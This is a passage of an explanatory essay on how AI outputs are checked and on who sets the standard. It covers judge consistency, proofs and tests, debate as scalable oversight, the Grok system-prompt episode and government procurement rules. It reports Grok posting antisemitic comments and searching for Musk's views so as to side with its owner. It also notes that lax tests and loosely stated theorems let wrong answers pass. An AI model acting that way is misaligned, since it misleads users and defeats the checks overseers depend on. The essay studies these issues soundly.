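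On difficult questions, where one model had written all six answers, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to keep a consistent preference in nearly a quarter of cases. Asking judges to write their own rubric first reduced one kind of inconsistency by 16% and another by 11%.

When a judge gives two incompatible verdicts on the same pair of answers, at least one is wrong, so a judge that does this on 25% of pairs must be wrong at least 12.5% of the time. Passing a consistency test is much weaker evidence about a judge's accuracy, since a judge that always preferred the longer answer would be perfectly consistent. Huyen describes a less extreme case from 2023, in which researchers raised GPT-4's consistency from 65% to 77.5% by adding examples to the prompt, but warned that the judge might just be making the same mistakes more consistently.

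Still, the more consistent of the study's 13 judges also tended to do better on two human-labeled benchmarks, with rank correlations between 0.79 and 0.89, though some of the questions came from one of those benchmarks. So inconsistency seems to be a useful warning sign among the judges people use. But establishing this required human labels, and the correlation could weaken if developers began training judges for consistency.

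People did badly on the same test, changing their preference on about a third of pairs in complex tasks. The paper counts this against human labels, but people may have no stable preference between two answers that are almost equally good. Random changes also tend to cancel out when a team averages several raters, whereas a judge's fixed preference for longer answers does not.

### Proofs, programs, measurements and events

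Some questions can be settled without a verdict from a person or a model. The clearest case is a machine-checked proof. A mathematician or a model writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks each step against fixed rules of logic. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how persuasive it sounds.

Somebody still has to judge whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose a model has to prove that there are infinitely many primes. The correct statement is that for every number *n* there is a prime larger than *n*. If the model leaves out "larger than *n*", it can answer 2 every time, and the proof-checking program will accept the proof. If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, anything can be proved from them. A person can catch these errors by reading the statement and its definitions. This may take minutes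 when reading the proof would take weeks. This reading is the independent check, especially if the model also wrote the statement.

The usual way to check computer code is to run it. In HumanEval, an early benchmark for code, one problem is to write a function that checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than some threshold. The benchmark runs the function on seven test cases with known answers. But a finite set of tests can't rule out every mistake. If the only test of a program for greatest common divisors is 15 and 20, a program that always returns 5 will pass. People have to decide which cases to test, and the lax tests in SWE-bench Pro show that they often leave some out.

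A model's score also depends on how many tries it gets. Huyen writes that HumanEval may let a model submit several programs for each problem and count the problem as solved if any of them passes. A model that solves five of ten problems with three tries each scores 50%, but someone using the model at work, without the tests, wouldn't know which of the three programs to keep.

Physical measurements can replace opinion in the same way. Huyen suggests that if an AI system schedules a data centre's workloads to save energy, the owner can measure how much it saves. But a meter measures only the energy used. The saving depends on what the centre would have used otherwise, so somebody has to choose that baseline, and also decide whether slower work is an acceptable trade-off. Huyen raises a similar problem with recommendation systems, since purchases may rise because of a sales campaign rather than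 the recommendations. Companies therefore run A/B tests, giving the new system to a random share of customers and comparing them with the rest.

Measurements can also be missing where they would be most useful. Doctors can check a suspected cancer with a biopsy, but they seldom take one from a patient whose scan looks healthy. If the radiologist and the AI tool both miss a tumour, there is no biopsy to reveal the mistake, at least until the patient falls ill.

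Forecasts have the advantage that nobody knows the answer when the model gives it, so neither the model nor its judge can have copied it. Suppose a model puts the chance that a court will order a recount in the county by 31 December at 70%. A common way to score this is the Brier score:

score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

An evaluator can score a forecast by squaring the difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A model that gives a 70% chance of a court ordering a recount scores 0.09 if the court orders one and 0.49 if it doesn't. One forecast shows little about the model's accuracy, since an event with a 70% chance fails to happen 30% of the time. Even with 100 separate forecasts of 70%, the share that came true could easily differ from 70% by nine points through luck. The evaluator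 also has to wait for the outcome and write rules beforehand for awkward cases, such as a court that orders a recount of only one precinct.

These checks cover only part of what people want from AI, because no program or meter can decide whether an essay is good or a post is misleading. Huyen warns that building only what is easy to measure is like searching for a lost key under a lamppost because the light is better there. She also expects more tasks to become checkable as AI systems learn to carry them out from start to finish, since it is easier to see who won a game of chess than to grade a single move.

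### Debates before a human judge

When a person has to decide, AI can help them see which facts the decision depends on. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a human judge picks the winner. One model might claim that the county's 41,212 votes exceed its number of registered voters. The other replies that the registration figure is a week old and that hundreds of people registered on election day. The judge then only has to look up one number. The hope is that false claims are easier to expose than to defend, which would give the honest side an advantage.

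Experiments from 2024 partly supported this. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues had debaters argue about a story that the judges could not read. People answered 88% of the questions correctly with the help of debates and 60% without help. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues used weaker models as the judges. Debate worked better than hearing from a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. It also worked better than letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but otherwise the results of that comparison were mixed.

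In the more recent *DeepFact* audits, an expert's reasons similarly competed with an AI checker's, and the audits made the experts' labels more accurate. Both *DeepFact* and the study by Khan and colleagues used questions that a text could settle. When the question is whether a post is misleading, there may be no source that settles it, and the better arguer may win regardless of who is right. This is more worrying because Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems are more persuasive than champion debaters.

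A debate also can't expose a mistake that both debaters share, since neither will raise it. Two copies of one model, for example, may have learned the same false figure for election-day registrations. A team can test whether debates help its own raters by using claims it already knows to be true or false. It should decide at random which debater argues for the truth, then compare the raters' accuracy with and without the debate. If it then uses debates to produce labels, it should still have raters label a random sample of claims without a debate.

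## Who has the authority to set the standard

No matter how a team protects its check, somebody still picks the raters, words the question and decides what counts as a failure. People debating who that should be often confuse the question of who is most often right with the question of who is entitled to decide and has to answer for the decision.

### Being right and being entitled to decide

Suppose a language model correctly predicts 98% of the rulings a platform's policy staff would make on knife advertisements, while the platform's moderators correctly predict 90%. The model's greater accuracy gives it no authority over the policy. If the staff ban advertisements for hunting knives tomorrow, the model's earlier verdicts allowing them will be out of date.

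The right to decide can come from a statute, a contract, ownership or being the person affected. A county board certifies an election because the law gives it that job, and a patient may refuse an operation even though the surgeon knows far more about it. People who are given the job of deciding usually have to answer for the result. A losing candidate can take the board to court, and voters or officials can replace its members. A statistician who estimates the count from a sample may be more accurate than a careless board, but has none of the board's powers or duties.

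One way to tell the questions apart is to ask whether a better track record would end the dispute. It should when two doctors disagree about whether a lump is cancer, but it wouldn't when a patient and a doctor disagree about whether six more months of life are worth the treatment.

### Fact-checkers against the crowd

Mündges (2026) sets out the position of the European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN) in *Community Notes Alone Won't Beat Disinformation*. He argues that "facts do not require a consensus vote to be accurate" and that requiring agreement between opposing camps lets partisans "hold facts hostage". The uncorrected claim about the Los Angeles vote update fits his complaint. He proposes a "fast lane" in which notes by certified fact-checkers appear at once or get priority. Fact-checkers could also verify the crowd's notes, so that urgent ones skip the vote.

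His figures are less convincing than his argument. Meta showed 900 notes in the first six months of its US program, and over a similar period it put fact-checking labels on about 35 million Facebook posts in the EU. But one fact-check can be used to label thousands of posts that repeat the same claim, so the two figures measure different things.

The main objection to the fact-checkers is about who has the right to attach a correction to a stranger's post, a question that stays open even when the claim is plainly false. Li and colleagues observe that large parts of the public don't trust professional fact-checking. Mündges wants platforms to use fact-checkers certified by bodies such as the EFCSN. But the EFCSN is itself a network of fact-checkers, so a sceptic would have to trust the profession to judge its own members.

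Fact-checkers can reply that doctors and lawyers also certify one another, and that a published fact-check shows its evidence. This reply is good when the evidence is a vote tally that anyone can look up, but weaker when a fact-checker judges a post misleading, since the professionals who rated posts from X often disagreed.

Advocates of crowd judgment start with who is entitled to set the standard. Li and colleagues describe Community Notes as moving authority "from a centralized entity to a decentralized collective". In their view, even AI-written notes get their legitimacy from the people who evaluate them.

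Critics can answer that trust and legitimacy are different. Nobody elected the raters, no rater has to answer for a bad verdict, and X chose the formula that turns their ratings into a decision. Defenders can reply that the formula is public and that no single official, editor or employee decides whether a note is helpful. This protects against one person imposing a view, but the notes can still be false.

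Some of Li and colleagues' ideas would make the theory harder to defend. One is for AI systems to debate a note's merits in front of the raters. Another is for software to adapt a note that raters have approved to similar posts, perhaps making small edits without anyone's approval. They raise this as an open question and suggest labelling such notes. But if legitimacy comes from evaluation, an edited note on a new post doesn't automatically have it, because raters approved the original wording for a different post.

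### What xAI told Grok

Developers have a practical claim to set the standard, because someone has to and they are the ones who can. "All models are 'aligned' to some set of ideals or preferences," the computing professor Jeremy Blackburn told PolitiFact. Developers align a model partly through training, which is slow and expensive, and partly through a system prompt, a set of instructions the model receives before the user's message. They can change a system prompt in minutes. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, which owns PolitiFact, warned that a single sentence in the prompt can fundamentally change a model's answers.

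The changes Elon Musk's company xAI made to Grok in the summer of 2025 are unusually well documented. Grok had told a user that the American right had been responsible for more political violence than the left since 2016. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. According to The Decoder, which summarises tests by The New York Times, by 6 July xAI had prompted Grok to give "politically incorrect" answers, and Grok then claimed that the left was associated with more violent incidents. By 11 July, the changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the newspaper's questions, mainly those about government and the economy. Its answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left, so the prompt had not overridden everything Grok learned in training.

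Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported that xAI had given Grok another new instruction, to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. The wording in BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* applies this to "subjective viewpoints", which is narrower than distrusting all reporting. Under that wording, Grok also needn't repeat the assumption to the user. A person who asked Grok whether a news story was true might therefore not have learned that xAI had already told it how to regard evidence from the media.

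In the same week, Grok posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler. xAI apologised, took it offline for a time and blamed an outdated instruction that had led Grok to mirror the tone of posts on X. The Decoder reports that xAI told Grok in the new prompts to trust its own "knowledge and values" and to assume bias both in the media and on X.

Then users noticed that the newest version, Grok 4, was searching for Musk's opinions before it answered controversial questions. According to The Decoder, its system prompt contained instructions to look for sources representing all parties, but none to look for Musk's views. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that Grok reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, and so looked for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. xAI added a line to the prompt requiring "independent analysis" not based on the stated beliefs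 of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

Reports conflict on whether xAI still allowed Grok to be politically incorrect after the fix. BusinessGhana reports that xAI removed the permission, but MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* quotes it as still in force for well-substantiated claims. They may be describing different versions, since xAI had dropped the permission from Grok 3 but not from Grok 4.

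xAI's best defence is that it published its prompts, which let outsiders follow the changes, and that it repaired what it broke. But the searches for Musk's views show how little a published prompt may reveal, because that behaviour came from somewhere else. And because Grok also drafts Community Notes and wrote an encyclopedia, xAI could shift the standard of evidence in all of these places by putting the same sentence into each system.

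OpenAI publishes more general rules in its Model Spec, first released in 2024. By default, its models should take an objective point of view and describe the significant positions on a disputed question fairly, especially those that reliable sources support. They should not push an agenda of their own on users. This is more even-handed than telling a model to presume that the media are biased, but OpenAI still decides which sources are reliable when it trains the model. OpenAI also judges whether its models follow the document, though outsiders can compare a model's answers with the published text and complain when they differ.

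### Truth-seeking as a condition of sale

Governments can overrule developers or refuse to buy from them. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), that allows US agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires that a model not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and that developers not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

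The government has a strong claim to set the standard for the models it buys. It is spending public money, it answers to voters and courts, and a buyer may say what it wants. The order says that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. It also gives examples of real inaccuracy, such as an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings.

But the order itself takes a side on DEI. It calls DEI one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies and lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among DEI's concepts. Whether and how far these exist is partly a question for research, and a model that summarised the research fairly might displease an official who had read the order. Russell Vought, who directs the White House's budget office, repeats the two principles in his guidance to agencies, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence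 Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), but leaves out the words "such as DEI".

Under Vought's guidance, each agency judges whether vendors comply, mostly from documents. A vendor must supply its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training and test results, guides for users and a way to report bad outputs. For some uses, an agency may also ask about system prompts or request tests with pairs of prompts that differ only in their politics. Agencies may end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

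The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) sets out a contract clause that requires the contractor to test its system on question sets the government defines or approves. If the government "reasonably determines" that the contractor has materially failed, it can demand corrections, then withhold payment or terminate the contract. The clause treats AI outputs as "advisory only" and forbids contractors to present them as replacing human judgement in government decisions with legal or significant effects.

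The department defines a neutral system as one that won't systematically favour or disfavour any party, ideology or viewpoint by default. This could conflict with truth-seeking. Suppose a test contains 100 claims by politicians from each of two parties, and 30 of one party's claims are false but only 10 of the other's. An accurate model would reject 30 claims from the first party and 10 from the second. An evaluator who expects equal treatment to produce equal numbers would call the model biased, and the contractor could pass the test by making it less accurate. Prompt pairs avoid this problem only if the facts on both sides are alike.

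The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, went further in its March draft of *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The draft let the government test models for truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content" with its own benchmarks, which it didn't have to disclose. It also barred models from refusing a task because of the vendor's own discretionary policies. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, report that the June version kept both provisions. The June version also barred vendors from embedding partisan judgements through training data or system prompts, and required the government to explain why it had terminated a contract.

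The government has good reason to keep test questions secret, since a developer who has them can train a model to pass. But it could still publish the criteria and some retired questions with their answers. If it publishes none of these, a vendor that fails can't tell whether its model or the answer key was wrong.

GSA issued the final clause on 28 September 2026, and it takes effect on 19 October. It replaces the earlier principles with a single duty to make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the government may still run automated tests for truthfulness, ideological content and "other factors determined by the Government", and may suspend a model at any time.

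In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’*, the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman welcomes the change and calls the earlier requirement unworkable. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people". She fears officials could use the phrase to reject a company whose content they dislike. The required effort is now fairly modest, but the government still decides what counts as ideological in its tests.

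### China's rules for public services

China regulates what AI services tell the public, regardless of who buys them. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate content that incites subversion of state power. A draft had required generated content to be true and accurate, but the final text requires only effective measures to make outputs more accurate and reliable, much as GSA retreated to reasonable efforts. The Measures also affect how reference standards are made, because developers who label training data must write clear labelling rules, train their raters and check a sample of the labels.

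In China, the Cyberspace Administration and other authorities enforce the standard. Services that can influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Under technical requirements published in 2024, people check a model's answers to at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

An acceptable answer is not necessarily true. In practice, Chinese AI services are not allowed to give an accurate account of how soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in 1989. The authorities have the legal power to forbid such an account, but that does not change what happened, and Chinese citizens have little chance of overturning the decision in court or at an election. American vendors can at least sue over a terminated contract, and critics had two rounds in which to comment on GSA's drafts.

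### AI systems as epistemic authorities

All these claimants are people or institutions, and people make mistakes. If an AI system makes fewer, perhaps its verdicts should be the reference standard and people should be tested against them.

Philosophers call someone an epistemic authority when their word gives others good reason to believe something. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) borrows a definition from Christoph Jäger. Roughly, someone is an epistemic authority for you in a field if they are in a substantially better position than you to know about it, are able and willing to help you find things out, and you rightly believe this of them. A medical student may therefore be an authority for a patient but not for a surgeon.

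Some philosophers, such as Alvin Goldman, require an authority to have beliefs and to be able to give reasons for its judgements, which might exclude a program that reads X-rays. Others, such as Rico Hauswald, require only that an authority be in a better position to provide reliable knowledge. Lange takes the second view because he finds it intuitively compelling that some AI systems are already authorities.

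The argument for full deference is based on track records. Suppose an AI system is right about 95% of true-or-false claims, an expert is right about 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree on 23 claims in 100, and the system is right about 19 of these. If the expert always defers, she is right 95% of the time. If she sticks to her own view in a random half of the disagreements, she is right 87.5% of the time. Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski used this kind of reasoning about human authorities. Lange calls the AI version "AI Preemptionism", the view that the system's output replaces the user's own reasons instead of being added to them.

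He rejects it for three reasons. A system with an excellent record can still miss something the user knows, and users may wrongly assume that it has taken everything into account. People who get their information from AI may also find it hard to notice when it misleads them, because it shows none of the hesitation that can reveal when a human expert is doing so. Finally, a doctor who replaces her own reasoning with a system's unexplained verdict no longer has her own grounds for the diagnosis.

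*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that a model's visible reasoning can lead people to see it as a superior mind and defer to it. The paper holds that legitimate authority requires people to understand well enough what the particular technology does, as most do when they trust a calculator.

Lange instead proposes treating the output as one weighty reason among others. Users defer by default but hold back in four cases: the question lies outside the system's validated field, there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has evidence that the system probably didn't consider. This is consistent with the arithmetic, since overruling the system raises the expert's accuracy only if she is right in more than half of the cases where she does it. If she overrules it on three claims in 100, each time because she has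 a document it never saw, and is right every time, her accuracy rises from 95% to 98%. If she overrules it on six and is right about three, her accuracy stays at 95%.

Lange also suggests that AI systems may have fewer conflicts of interest, since they work without social or economic pressure. Grok is evidence against this, because even if a model has no career to protect, its owner can rewrite its instructions after an answer he dislikes.

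Both views assume that someone already knows the system is more reliable, but showing this requires a standard. If the standard is the experts' own labels, every disagreement counts as the system's error, so it can never appear better than the experts. If the standard is another AI system, the two may share errors. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* cites agreement of only 63% and 66% among human raters on two well-known collections. Such low agreement is a reason to doubt the human labels, but it doesn't show that a machine's labels are better.

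When an AI system and human experts disagree, outcomes can show who is right without relying on either side's judgment. If an AI system and a radiologist disagree about 200 scans, biopsies and later illness can show who was right more often. Forecasts and machine-checked proofs allow the same kind of comparison. In such fields an AI system can prove better than every available expert, and it would then be unreasonable to keep using the experts' opinions as the answer key. Its authority would still extend only to cases like those in the test, so a record on adults' scans wouldn't cover children's.

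Outcomes are less helpful for judging contested interpretations. Researchers could show the post about 41,212 votes to 1,000 people and count how many come away believing in fraud. An AI system might predict that number better than any fact-checker. But even if it correctly predicted 200, someone would still have to decide whether misleading one reader in five makes a post misleading, and more survey data wouldn't settle that.

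When an AI system judges whether something follows a rule, it is predicting how whoever has authority over the rule would decide. That person's decision would remain the standard even if the system predicted it perfectly. The system could still help by showing that staff have ruled differently on two identical advertisements, but the staff would then have to choose which ruling to keep.

The firmest limit on an AI system's authority to set the standard is that some standards depend on values. Suppose a system correctly calculates that a lower cut-off for calling a scan suspicious would find 5 more cancers among 10,000 patients and send 200 healthy people for biopsies. Better predictions would make those numbers more exact, but they wouldn't settle how many needless biopsies are acceptable for one earlier diagnosis. A health authority could let the system choose the cut-off, but that would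 be the health authority's own decision, and it would still be responsible for explaining to a patient why she was sent for a biopsy.
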